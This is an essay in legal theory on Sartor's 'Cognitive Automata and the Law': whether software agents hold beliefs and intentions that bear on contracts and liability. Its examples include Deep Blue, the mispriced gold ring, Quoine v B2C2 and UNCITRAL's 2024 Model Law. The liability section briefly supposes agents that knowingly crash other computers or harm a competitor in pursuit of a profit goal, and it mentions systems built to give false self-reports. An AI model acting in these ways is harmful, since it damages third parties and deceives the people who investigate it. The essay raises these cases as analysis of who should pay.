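# Giovanni Sartor's "Cognitive Automata and the Law": whether software agents have intentions that the law should count

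## The chess program: how Sartor ascribes beliefs and goals to software

Giovanni Sartor's *Cognitive automata and the law* is an article in legal theory about computer programs that make contracts and take other steps with legal effect. Sartor argues that such programs can have beliefs, goals and intentions in a sense that matters to the law, and that these states can change the rights and duties of the people who use the programs. He does not think a program has to be conscious or have its own rights and duties for this to be true. The article appeared online in October 2009 in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, when Sartor was a professor of legal informatics and legal theory at the European University Institute in Florence and at the University of Bologna.

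Sartor had been working on the subject for most of the decade. He edited the proceedings of a 2002 workshop on the law of electronic agents, and Bing and Sartor's *The law of electronic agents* (2003) collected the legal contributions to a European research project on ethical behaviour among programs that trade information. Sartor (2006), in a working paper also called *Cognitive automata and the law*, wrote of attributing "intentional (mental) states" to programs. The abstract of the 2009 article drops "mental" and uses "cognitive states", which suits a lawyer who wants to avoid taking a position on the nature of minds.

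*Law of Electronic Agents* (2002), a web page that an Italian research group maintained, defines a software agent as a computer system that sits in some environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. By contrast, the programmers of something like a payroll program have to anticipate every step. According to the page, researchers agreed on little about agents beyond their autonomy. For Sartor, the important point is that a software agent carries out a task without its user reviewing each step. He has in mind a cartoon shop assistant that shows customers round a virtual antiques shop and proposes terms, or a program that hunts for deals in a market and bargains with people and other programs.

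These programs create a legal problem because much of the law presupposes a mind. A party to a contract intends to be bound by it. A mistaken party has a false belief, a fraudster causes one in somebody else, and malice is an intention to harm. When a program concludes a contract that no human has looked at, nobody in particular seems to have had the relevant belief or intention.

Sartor objects to two obvious ways the law could avoid attributing mental states to programs. First, legislators could remove mental notions from the law altogether, for people as well as programs. Legal judgments would then diverge from how people ordinarily understand one another, and from a sense of justice that often depends on what someone knew or meant. Second, in what Sartor calls the behaviouristic approach, legislators could keep the mental notions for people and write parallel rules for programs that attach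 legal effects directly to observable acts, such as sending a message. This would make the law more complicated, and similar cases would be decided differently depending on whether a person or a program had acted. Sartor instead proposes keeping one set of rules and reading words like "belief" and "intention" neutrally enough to cover some artefacts as well as people.

### Predicting Deep Blue

Sartor draws on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett for the neutral reading. Dennett distinguished three "stances", or strategies for explaining and predicting a thing's behaviour.

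Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical condition and the laws of nature. For example, a stone dropped from the tower of Pisa will be falling at about 5 metres per second after half a second, because gravity accelerates it at about 10 metres per second squared. Sartor notes that the same calculation works for his mobile phone or for himself. Someone who takes the design stance skips the physics and assumes that a thing will work as designed. Sartor expects his new lighter to spark when he presses the button, though he doesn't know what is inside it. The design stance also works for living things, because evolution keeps lungs suited to absorbing oxygen, much as a designer would.

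The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to pursue those wants. "Intentional" here has its philosophical sense of being about something, so a fear of rain is an intentional state just as much as a plan to buy an umbrella.

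Sartor's main illustration, which he borrows from Dennett, is a chess program. A champion playing IBM's Deep Blue to avenge Garry Kasparov's defeat could not use the physical stance, because that would require knowing the electrical state of every component in the machine. It would be like predicting a human opponent's next move from the chemistry of each brain cell. From the design stance, the champion knows only that IBM's engineers wanted a program that plays well, which doesn't help in deciding whether a particular rook is safe. Even a programmer who helped build the system could not run its instructions in their head. So the champion reasons as they would against a person, assuming that the program is trying to win, will take a piece whenever it gains more than it loses in the exchange, and is good enough to notice the chance. On those assumptions, the champion should move the rook.

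This shows only that an opponent at the board has no better way of predicting Deep Blue, not that Deep Blue has goals. An engineer with a log of the program's search and plenty of time could perhaps predict its moves without mentioning any. Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, describe the machine as an engineer would: it examines its possible moves, the likely replies to each and the possible answers to those replies, and scores the results. They still find it natural to say that the program has goals and information. On Sartor's view, the descriptions are compatible. The lower stances add detail to the intentional one and explain its failures, as when a programming error explains a strange move.

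The opponent's position may be the one that matters for the law. Someone who deals with a software agent is in the same position as the chess champion, because the code is usually secret and nobody could study it in the middle of a negotiation. They don't have to assume that the program is perfectly rational, since a person who knows its weaknesses can predict its mistakes, as friends can predict each other's. In *The Phantom Agent*, which defends a similar position, Gervais and Nay (2026) call the intentional stance a practical necessity for legal actors who face today's AI systems, though they think it was optional for most of the history of computing. Sartor already thought it unavoidable in 2009, for much simpler programs.

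People talk this way about companies too. An outsider explaining why Microsoft released a new version of its operating system will say that the company intended to reduce piracy and expected its competitors to behave in a certain way. The outsider need not know who inside Microsoft held these views, or believe that any one person held them all. Sartor extends the point to combinations of people and software. In an online shop, the managers set the strategy without knowing the prices, which are entered by staff who don't know the strategy, and the software concludes each sale without any data on why its settings change. Yet the shop as a whole sells rationally, and a visitor to the website deals with it as one party.

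Sartor concludes that the agency of an organisation is more than a fiction or a by-product of legal rules, since it rests on everybody's need to predict what the organisation will do. Gervais and Nay also use the example of companies, but they describe corporate intent in criminal law as an explicit legal fiction, which courts construct by adding up what several employees knew or by imputing one employee's state of mind to the firm. The difference also matters for software, because a court can drop a fiction when it becomes inconvenient, but if Sartor is right, software has intentions for the court to recognise.

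### Interpretation or internal state

Sartor sets out two accounts of what a cognitive state is. On the interpretive account, to say that a chess program "wants" to take a rook is just to say that one can predict its moves by ascribing that goal to it, whatever its internal workings. The same goes for an amoeba that "wants" food. On the realist account, cognitive states are particular internal conditions of the system, and behaviour is only evidence of them.

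A realist needs to say which internal conditions count, and here Sartor gives definitions. An internal state of a system is a belief that a certain situation exists when:

- the system adopts the state because of situations of that kind, so that the state and the situation vary together; and
- being in the state helps the system to behave as the situation requires.

An internal state is a goal of achieving a certain result when:

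- the system tends to bring the result about for as long as it is in the state; and
- once the system has achieved the result, it abandons the state, or changes it so that it no longer produces the behaviour.

A shopping program meets the conditions for having a goal if its user gives it a description of some goods, it keeps trying to buy them, and it deletes the description from its task queue after the purchase. A hungry animal also meets them, because its biochemical states drive it to look for food and cease when it has eaten.

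Sartor illustrates belief with a web order form that has a slot for the buyer's name. The entry tends to match the name of the person ordering, which lets the site deal with that person as its customer. So the site "believes" that the entry is the buyer's name, and a customer who enters a false name deceives it. This view is useful because it would let courts apply the ordinary rules on deception, at least by analogy. According to Sartor, lawyers in most countries were reluctant to do this, so legislatures had to pass special statutes on computer fraud.

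The word "tends" is important because, if a state had to match the situation every time to count as a belief, there could be no false beliefs and nobody could deceive a website. Sartor therefore needs an account of what the slot normally indicates, even when the entry is wrong. He acknowledges that this is a difficult philosophical issue but doesn't pursue it. Such an account is easy to give for an order form, because everyone knows what the slot is for, but it would be harder to give for a system whose internal states nobody designed.

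The interpretive and realist accounts differ over an example about draughts. Two programs make exactly the same moves in every position. One calculates, comparing moves by their chance of leading to a better position and allowing for the opponent's replies. The other looks up its move in a huge table that covers every possible position. On the interpretive account, anyone who ascribes beliefs and goals to the first program must ascribe the same ones to the second. A realist can distinguish the programs by their internal workings, although Sartor's own conditions separate them only in part. The table program must still register the current position somehow, and because that record varies with the board and leads to a suitable move, it seems to count as a belief. But the program has no state that stands for winning, and no process that works out moves from such a state.

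Sartor says that lawyers do not have to choose between interpreting a program's behavior and inspecting its internal states. A system usually behaves as if it had a belief because it has an internal state of the right kind, so the two accounts will normally agree. They are also useful to different people. A counterparty interprets the program's behavior to work out what it believes and intends, and inspection can establish whether the counterparty was right.

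The draughts programs barely test this claim, since no opponent would ever have a reason to treat them differently. A single act that fits two different states is a harder test. Suppose a program sends a message that looks innocent but crashes the computer that receives it. Sartor makes the user's liability depend on why the program sent the message, which the message alone cannot show. The interpretive account might still work if the program's conduct on other occasions revealed the reason. Otherwise, the reason could be found only inside the program, and a lawyer who wanted to know it would have to be a realist about the program's intentions.

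Lagioia and Sartor, who repeat the 2009 definitions almost unchanged, also treat intention as an internal state, and say that establishing it requires looking at how the system is built and how it functions. This is straightforward for some systems, such as those with a "belief-desire-intention" architecture. Such a program keeps separate stores for its information and goals, along with a library of plans, and it has a given intention when it has selected the corresponding plan. For other systems, inspection may fail because the program's state at the time of the act is gone, or because the program is a deep neural network whose configuration does not reveal the intention. Investigators could ask the system to report on itself, but a developer could build it to give false reports. The remaining option is a presumption that criminal courts already use for people, that someone who acts with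 full awareness intends the highly likely results that they could have foreseen.

Behaviour therefore still matters as evidence, and for the programs now in use it may be most of the evidence there is. Gervais and Nay gave an AI agent the task of building a web service with user authentication, then sabotaged its environment with missing software, file-permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. Over fifty trials the agent kept changing its methods but never changed its objective, even in the trials where it gave up. This is strong evidence that the agent meets one half of Sartor's definition of a goal, that of tending towards a result. The experiment could not show which internal state, if any, caused the behaviour, and Gervais and Nay do not claim that the agent desired anything.

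The claim that lawyers need not choose between the two accounts holds for ordinary cases, where both give the same answer. When the answers differ, Sartor chooses differently in different areas of law. In contract, he usually lets the counterparty's reasonable interpretation prevail, even if it was wrong. For the message that crashes a computer, he wants to know what the program was actually trying to do.

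### Objections from lawyers

Sartor argues that the law deals in beliefs and intentions, even though courts can observe only behaviour. Some lawyers would object that the law deals only in behaviour because courts cannot see into anyone's mind, so it makes no difference what people ascribe to programs. Sartor replies that this confuses the evidence with what it proves. Even professional psychologists have access only to other people's behaviour, yet everyone manages to find out what others believe and want. A judge who hears that the defendant bought a gun treats the purchase as a clue to an intention to kill, whereas a truly behaviouristic court would consider only the purchase itself.

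The reply works well for murder and less well for contracts. Gervais and Nay cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which a man who had signed away his farm said he had only been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Gervais and Nay infer that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and was never a description of anyone's state of mind. Sartor concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that contract law gives the parties' actual mental states only limited weight and that the need to protect the other side can override them. But the court still used the concept of intention when it disregarded what Zehmer privately meant, because it asked what a reasonable person would have taken him to intend. Sartor wants to apply the concept to software from the outside in the same way.

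Another worry is that ascribing intentions to a program treats machines as people's equals and denies that only humanity is, in Kant's phrase, an end in itself. Sartor answers that he is asking whether a program's states can affect the legal position of human beings and companies. He sets aside the separate question of whether some future machine might deserve protection for its own sake. Gervais and Nay draw the same distinction between status and attribution, and it seems sound.

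The last objection is that lawyers should stay out of the theory of mind, because they need models they can agree on, and philosophers, psychologists and neurologists have not agreed on one. Sartor says he is offering no deep theory, only some "rather superficial considerations" that respect common sense. This is a little too modest, because Dennett's view is one of the contested theories. A lawyer can use the intentional stance to make predictions without taking sides, but a lawyer who claims that a website literally has a false belief is taking a side, and Sartor has to defend that claim against at least one prominent philosopher.

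### Searle, plants and viruses

The philosopher John Searle held that all mental activity is either conscious or potentially conscious. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France, but only because the belief could in principle become conscious. Searle regarded everything else in the brain as physiology. If he is right, a program that could never be conscious has no beliefs, even if ascribing beliefs to it predicts its behavior well.

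Sartor rejects the view that intentions require consciousness because it would force people to give up the intentional stance towards everything that is not human, unless they defined consciousness so loosely that it meant very little. He suggests distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. A system has direct intentionality when others can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. It has reflexive intentionality when it can also see itself as having beliefs and goals, and can adjust its behaviour accordingly. People and human organisations have both kinds, whereas animals and software agents have only the direct kind. He also denies that a system needs a sense of duty, or the capacity to follow a rule against its own desires, before it can have intentions.

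This is a weak reply to Searle, who did not dispute that such ascriptions are useful. His followers can predict chess programs by ascribing goals to them and still hold that the ascriptions are false. Gervais and Nay have a better answer, at least for lawyers. They address Searle's related claim that any meaning in a computer's states is derived from its human designers, and reply that the law has never required intent to be original rather than derived. Courts routinely work with corporate intent and delegated authority, which are both openly derivative.

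This answer creates a problem for Sartor, though, because if derivative or even fictional intent is enough, lawyers no longer need to hold that programs have cognitive states. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite for the opposing view, describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions and create risks. They think the law can handle them either by ascribing an intention to them anyway or by holding them to a standard of reasonable behaviour. A court could use the second strategy without Sartor's account. It would probably still need his account for the first, because it would have to decide which intention to ascribe, and the natural candidate is the goal that best explains what the program did.

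The opposite complaint is that Sartor's criteria are far too broad. He himself says that a plant which starts producing toxins "knows" that a parasite is attacking it, and that a virus which alters its protein coat is trying to resist its host's antibodies. He excludes things like the sea and the wind because they cannot select behaviour to suit an objective. A household thermostat, however, appears to meet his criteria. Its sensor varies with the room's temperature, and its "heating on" state warms the room to a set temperature and then ends. A critic can fairly say that if a thermostat has beliefs, the word "belief" no longer implies whatever made beliefs matter to judges.

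Sartor gives part of an answer when he remarks that the intentional stance is more useful the wider the range of behaviour a system can select from. Deep Blue has a great many options and the thermostat has two, so the difference is one of degree. He seems content with this, since he expects his framework to cover vending machines and cash dispensers as well. A separate condition limits the consequences, because a program's states become legally relevant only when a user has left a decision to the program's own information and reasoning, without reviewing the result. This excludes viruses, since nobody has delegated anything to them. The owner of a vending machine has delegated a little, and on Sartor's criteria a customer who inserts a metal slug deceives the machine in the same way as someone who enters a false name deceives the order form.

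## The gold ring sold as silver: contracts made by software agents

Sartor uses the term "cognitive delegation" for cases where a user lets a program determine, from its own information and reasoning, whether to act and on what terms. He argues that the decision to delegate binds the user to each contract the software agent makes. He rejects as a fiction other lawyers' explanation that the user wanted the contract, foresaw it, or at least ought to have foreseen it. A dealer who sets an agent to sell old jewellery doesn't know which pieces it will sell or for how much, and there would be little point in using the agent if the dealer had to work this out beforehand. But the dealer did want to entrust that kind of sale to the agent, and buyers could see this.

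A shopkeeper who uses a computer to work out a price delegates some thinking to it, but still reads the figure and adopts it. A mistake in the software therefore becomes the shopkeeper's own mistake, and a court can ignore the software. For this reason, Sartor counts a program's own states only when nobody reviews the result.

The main rival view is that a software agent merely transmits its user's will, much as a telephone does. According to Dahiyat's *Law and software agents* (2020), supporters of this view argue that it encourages users to choose and supervise their programs carefully. Dahiyat thinks it suits older systems in which two companies' computers exchange routine orders under a prior agreement, but is too harsh on the users of more autonomous programs. He lists Sartor's point about delegation among the arguments for this view, which is misleading because Sartor agrees that the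 user must honour the contract but denies that the program only carries a message.

Sartor gives the example of an agent that moves onto a financial marketplace's computers to buy and resell shares. In Italian law a contract is complete when the acceptance reaches the person who made the offer. If the agent were only a messenger, acceptance of its offer would have to travel back to the user's system before the purchase was final, and the agent couldn't resell the shares until then. Sartor would let the acceptance take effect when it reaches the agent, as it would with a human representative. The delay is a good reason to reject the messenger model, though a legislature could also remove it with a narrow rule about when messages arrive.

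By 2009 legislators had largely settled that such contracts were binding. Section 107(d) of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model statute that only two American states had adopted, bound the user of an electronic agent to its operations "even if no individual was aware" of them. Under article 12 of the United Nations' 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts, a contract could be valid without any human review. These rules established that there was a contract, but they didn't cover what should happen when the program made a serious mistake.

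### Twenty euros for a gold ring

Sartor imagines an agent that sells old jewellery online and sets its prices by weight, age and material. It takes its information from a database prepared by an expert, who has mistakenly entered a solid gold ring as silver with a gold coating. The agent offers the ring for 20 euros, a fair price for silver, and a buyer accepts. Anyone looking at the photograph on the website could easily have read "solid gold 18 K" on the ring.

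On the behaviouristic approach, the sale is valid because one side sent an offer and the other sent an acceptance. The buyer keeps the ring even if they had read the inscription and knew that a gold ring was being sold as silver. Sartor considers this absurd and thinks the problem is general. Nobody can list in advance the outward acts that will always accompany a given intention, so a rule that attaches legal effects to the acts alone invites tricks. For instance, someone might ask an agent to forward text that reads like an offer. Sartor would say that no contract results if the person knew, or should have known, that the agent was only forwarding text.

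Sartor treats the ring the same way. The agent offered the ring for 20 euros because it believed the ring was silver. The buyer could infer that belief from the offer and see from the photograph that it was false. Sartor says that legal systems generally let a person cancel a contract for an important mistake that the other side could have recognised. He would give the dealer the same right, so the contract is voidable, meaning that it stands unless the dealer cancels it.

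The qualification about recognising the mistake comes from the protection of reliance, which lets a counterparty's reasonable interpretation prevail even when it was wrong. So if the photograph had been blurred and nothing else had revealed the error, the dealer would have lost the ring. Sartor thinks this principle makes it safer to ascribe intentions, since people can act on a reasonable reading of one another knowing that the law will protect them if the reading is wrong. Some lawyers instead see the principle as evidence that contract law has abandoned intentions. Sartor accepts that his approach and the behaviouristic one agree in the vast majority of sales, and differ only when the counterparty knew or should have known about the mistake.

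Such cases may be rare. Dahiyat points out that online merchants constantly offer large discounts and free goods, so a buyer has little reason to suspect a mistake. On that view, a price of 20 euros alone would prove almost nothing, and the dealer would have to rely on the photograph.

Sartor has a separate rule for deceit, which depends on who set the disputed term. A court should ask whether anyone deceived the user if the user set the term, or whether anyone led the agent into error if the agent set it. In a variation that Sartor raises, the buyer planted the false entry for item 25 in the database. The dealer may never have thought about item 25, so the buyer deceived the program.

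This variation supports Sartor better than his original example does. In the original, a human expert misclassified the ring, and a court could treat the expert's mistake as the dealer's. In the variation, the buyer plants the entry, so no human on the dealer's side held the false belief. To apply the ordinary law of deceit, a court would have to find the belief in the program or pretend that the dealer had held it.

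Sartor had used the ring in earlier work, so it had already attracted comment before 2009. In a 2008 workshop paper, *Defects of the will in software agents contracting*, Andrade, Novais and colleagues considered it under Portuguese law, which requires a mistake to be both important and excusable, meaning that an average person in the same position could have made it. They think an agent could be excused for trusting a caption that said "silver", but perhaps not for selling as silver an item marked "Gold 18 K", since its own knowledge should have prevented the mistake. The inscription therefore helps the dealer by making the mistake recognisable to the buyer, but it may also make the mistake inexcusable.

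However, Andrade and colleagues put the words in the item's title, where the agent would find them, while Sartor put them in a photograph. An agent that worked only from a database could hardly be expected to read them there. The mistake would be less excusable if the agent could read images, so under the Portuguese rule a user with a more capable agent might find it harder to get out of a bad sale.

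Andrade and colleagues also describe a breakdown that is hard to call a mistake. One agent asks 80 for an item. The other bids 0, then about 388, then about 4,544 and finally almost 7.9 million, which the first agent accepts. They would treat the bidding agent like a person who signs something while drunk or hypnotised, and let its user cancel the contract. They admit that finding out how an agent reached its decision will sometimes be almost impossible. The ring is an easy case in this respect, because anyone can open the database and read the entry.

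### Thirteen trades in Singapore

The Singapore Court of Appeal decided a real dispute about trading programs in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, so it lost access to outside prices and the exchange's list of offers gradually shrank. B2C2, a trading firm, had its own program on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written that program to use a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether whenever it found too few offers to work from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

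Two other traders had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software calculated from the depleted list that they might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In thirteen trades at about 250 times the market rate, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine replied that the trades were invalid because the two traders had been mistaken and B2C2 knew or should have known it.

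The majority of the court readily found that there were contracts. The parties hadn't known that the trades would take place, but they had chosen to deal through programs and accepted what the programs did within their set limits. This is close to cognitive delegation. On the question of mistake, the judges stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. They concluded that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, Boonen, from the time of programming up to the trade, and they didn't consider what either program had registered. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his preset price, and whether he had set out to exploit that.

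The majority held that Boonen had not known of any mistake by the traders. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To know of a mistake, he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" of events. The majority also held that the traders had made no mistake about the terms of the trades. Both sides' programs had worked as written, and the traders had only been wrong to assume that the exchange would not fail.

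Lord Mance, who dissented, agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but objected that the majority's test ignored the circumstances of the actual trades and required almost prophetic foresight from the programmer. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He found the answer plain, because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have let Quoine undo the trades, since no third party stood to lose.

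The important difference from the ring case is that the jewellery agent had false information about what it was selling, while B2C2's program had none. The program correctly registered that there were too few offers and quoted the price that Boonen had chosen for that situation.

Nobody argued the case on Sartor's lines, but one can try to extend his rule to it. The best candidate for a mistaken program is the exchange's own software, which kept a running estimate of whether each borrower could repay. Such an estimate normally varies with the borrower's real position and helps the exchange respond to it, so it seems to meet Sartor's conditions for a belief. On the night of the trades it was arguably false, because it reflected a depleted list of offers and not the wider market. The outcome then depends on whether B2C2 could have recognised the mistake. Its program could not, and no human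 was watching, though any trader who had looked would have seen it at once. The trades stand if the test is what the program could detect, but Lord Mance was right if the test is what a reasonable trader would have noticed. Sartor's rule doesn't settle which test to use when both sides have delegated the deal to programs.

The judgment also shows that Sartor was too quick to say that legal systems in general would release a human seller of the ring. The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871 about a man who bought new oats believing they were old. A seller who notices such an error and says nothing can still enforce the sale, unless the age of the oats was part of the bargain. By the same reasoning, a human jeweller who sold a gold ring for 20 euros, thinking it was silver, might have no remedy in English law even against a buyer who knew the truth.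 The sale of the ring is therefore voidable only in some countries. This does not affect Sartor's main proposal that the same rule should apply to people and programs, whatever that rule is.

The majority's method may not last, because it relies on a court being able to ask why a programmer made a program respond in a particular way. The developer of a language model may have nothing useful to say about one price that the model agreed to in one negotiation. The trial judge expected the law to develop differently for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Sartor's account doesn't depend on whether a program is deterministic, since even a completely deterministic chess program can have beliefs and goals in his sense.

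### Expectations in place of beliefs

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, as a text for states to copy into their own legislation. UNCITRAL (2025), as the commission is known, published it with an official guide. Under article 7, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, whatever an automated system does counts as the act of the person who uses it for that purpose, and the user can't escape merely because the outcome was unexpected. Article 8 makes an exception. The other party may not rely on an action if:

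- the user could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

Article 8 seems to produce Sartor's result for the ring. The dealer could not reasonably have expected the agent to offer solid gold for 20 euros. According to the guide, an action is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had they known of it from the outset. The buyer should have realized from the photograph that the dealer did not expect such an offer. So the buyer cannot enforce the sale, and no one has to determine what the agent believed. Article 8 also covers a buyer who plants a false entry in the database, because that buyer knows the dealer doesn't expect the result.

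This weakens Sartor's case against rules that don't refer to a program's cognitive states. He showed that a crude rule that treats any exchange of the right messages as a contract gives absurd results. Article 8 is less crude because it relies on what the people involved could expect and know, which is enough to decide the ring case.

The two approaches can still give different results. Suppose the dealer has told the agent to clear old stock at almost any price. The dealer could then well have expected an offer of 20 euros for a gold ring, so article 8 might not help, even if the agent made this offer only because of the false entry and the buyer knew it. The mistake would still count under Sartor's rule. The reverse is true of the bidder that went from 0 to 7.9 million. Its user could not have expected the final bid and the seller must have realised this, so article 8 applies easily, but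 it is hard to identify any false belief behind the bid.

UNCITRAL rejects Sartor's premise. Its guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will and denies that they have a "mind". The drafters considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when a program had acted. One suggestion was to look at the program's design and the circumstances in which the party put it to work, which resembles the majority's approach in Singapore. The drafters dropped the idea because legal requirements vary so much, and the Model Law leaves judges to decide how to establish what a party knew or intended.

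Article 8 also has the defect that Sartor warned of when he objected to separate rules for people and programs. UNCITRAL generally aims to avoid having two regimes, but according to the guide, article 8 departs from that aim by applying only to automated contracts. Some of those involved thought the article unnecessary or even undesirable, so it is optional. A country that adopted both article 8 and the rule in *Smith v Hughes* might release a dealer whose program sold the gold ring as silver but bind a dealer who made the same mistake in person. Sartor predicted this kind of incoherence, although here the program's user gets the better treatment.

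Businesses can also settle the matter between themselves. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted clauses for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The institute has not yet approved the May 2026 draft, which offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an action outside the limits or purposes set in the contract, an action the parties could not reasonably have expected, or an action that departs from the user's own settings or objectives.

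The dealer who sold the ring would do best with the second definition, because the jewellery agent followed its settings and priced the ring correctly for the material in the database. In one version of the clause on attribution, a user simply escapes the legal effects of any unexpected outcome. Combined with the first or third definition, this version would release the user even if the counterparty could not have noticed that anything was wrong. Sartor's rule and article 8 both protect such a counterparty. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer other versions in which the user must object promptly, or in which both sides review the action together.

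### Whether anyone has to intend the contract

Recent work on AI agents has reopened the question of whether a contract needs an intention. Common-law teachers have long taught an "objective" theory, which judges the parties by their outward conduct, as the court did in *Lucy v. Zehmer*. An abstract reprinted on LexBlog notes that the theory seems to let language models make contracts without having mental states. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, takes this as a reason to think that lawyers have misunderstood the theory. He argues that outward conduct matters as evidence of what people intend, and that there is no good reason to enforce a model's output that is "entirely disconnected from subjective intent". *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) summarises his view that an AI agent can no more intend a contract than a cloud that happens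 to spell out a sentence can intend to communicate it.

Sartor and Toomey both think that the law looks at behaviour to infer intentions. Sartor can reply that a software agent's offer, unlike the cloud's sentence, is connected to somebody's intention, because a user chose to send the agent out to make contracts. Toomey's argument is strongest against the idea that two programs could agree without any such choice behind them, which Sartor never claimed. They would still disagree about how much a general decision to delegate can cover. The dealer plainly intended the agent to sell jewellery, but it is less clear that this intention covers every term the agent might settle. For any terms it doesn't cover, Sartor needs the agent's own intentions, which Toomey says do not exist.

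Contract scholars have not settled the matter. David Hoffman, who also co-wrote the paper on gap filling, discusses Toomey's article in his blog post *Agentic...Zombies?*. He calls the objective theory a doctrine that "everyone teaches and almost nobody believes", and thinks Toomey gets one big thing right and another less right. He discloses that he recently co-wrote a white paper taking the opposite position.

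## The message that crashes a computer: liability for what a software agent intends

A software agent can also harm people who never agreed to deal with it, for example by wiping a stranger's files or overloading a website. To work out who has to pay, Sartor starts from the law on damage caused by things, under which the thing's custodian is liable. The custodian is usually the owner, or else whoever has borrowed or leased the thing.

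Software agents rarely have a single owner. One company may hold a patent on the technology, another the copyright in the code and a third the rights in the database, while the user controls only the particular combination. Sartor thinks it may be unfair to hold the user responsible for a programming error, because the user often has neither access to the source code nor the right to decode it. Lawmakers could extend the idea of a custodian to developers, as French law had begun to do, or leave such errors to product liability and consumer protection.

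The European Union has since partly adopted the product liability approach. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must prove that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. However, only individuals can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for professional purposes, so a company whose sales computer crashed could not claim under the directive. According to Law & More's *AI liability*, a law firm's guide, the EU's AI Act creates no claim for damages, and the European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

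Where the user is the right person to sue, there is still a choice between fault and strict liability. Under a fault rule, users pay only if they negligently failed to control the agent. Victims could seldom prove this about a program meant to act without supervision, so Sartor expects that nobody would pay in many cases, maybe most. Under strict liability, users pay for any damage their agents cause, which is harsh when they could not have foreseen or prevented it. Sartor would soften this with a test from the economic analysis of law, which puts the cost on whoever could most cheaply have prevented the damage or insured against it. This may be the developer for some failures and the user for others. A court could also consider the victim's own carelessness.

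### Two identical messages

Sartor thinks that software agents raise an issue that other technology does not when a court has to decide what an agent has caused. Suppose that an agent sends the message "price offered Euro 75" to another computer, which crashes because of a fault in its own software. Without the message there would have been no crash. But every event has countless necessary conditions, and lawyers need a way to decide which ones count as causes. One test limits causation to an act's normal effects. An offer of 75 euros does not normally crash a computer. This crash also required an extraordinary factor, the fault, so on this test the message was only the occasion for the crash, and the user of the agent that sent it is not liable. Strict liability does not change this result, because it removes the need to prove carelessness but still requires proof of causation.

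Suppose two agents send this message on separate occasions, and the computer crashes both times. One agent wanted to buy something. The other knew about the fault and sent the message to crash the computer. The test depends only on what such messages normally do, so it excuses both users. Sartor accepts this for the buying agent but finds it absurd for the sabotaging one. A person who knowingly exploited the fault could hardly escape liability by pointing out that price offers are usually harmless. If the users of sabotaging agents could escape it, people would have an incentive to build agents that look for weaknesses in other computers and attack them with innocent-looking messages.

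Sartor therefore makes the user liable for damage that the agent intended, foresaw, or should have foreseen and avoided. The user would have to pay even if the agent was not trying to do harm. For example, the agent might really want to buy but send an offer that it knows will crash the seller's computer, or it might fail to read a warning that the seller had posted for bidders. If the agent took all the care that the activity required, the user would owe nothing, unless the user would have been strictly liable for doing the same thing personally.

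Sartor compares this to vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, whether or not the employer could have foreseen it. The comparison covers only this rule. By "liable" Sartor means only "obliged to pay compensation", and only the user is liable. When he says that an agent has breached a duty of care, he means that it has malfunctioned as a device for making decisions, and that its user should pay as the user of any faulty machine would.

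The argument about incentives is weaker than it looks. Someone who sends out an agent to attack other computers has a malicious intention, and a court could rely on that without asking what the agent intended. The agent's intention matters most when the user did not expect an attack. Sartor says that even then the user could easily have prevented the damage by constraining the agent. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier point that users have no control over the code. The user can tell an agent not to exploit faults, but whether it obeys depends largely on the developer, so by Sartor's own test the developer may be the better person to sue.

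Employers also have ways of influencing their staff that users may lack. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, analyses AI agents using the economics of delegation and the law of agency. He doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months from a $100,000 investment, and asks what implicit limits apply to the agent's conduct. Crashing a competitor's shop might well serve that goal. If Kolt is right, making the user pay would still compensate the competitor but might do less to prevent the attack.

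### Proving what the agent knew

In his example, Sartor assumes there are enough clues to tell the two agents apart. This would be the hard part of a real case, because the messages are identical.

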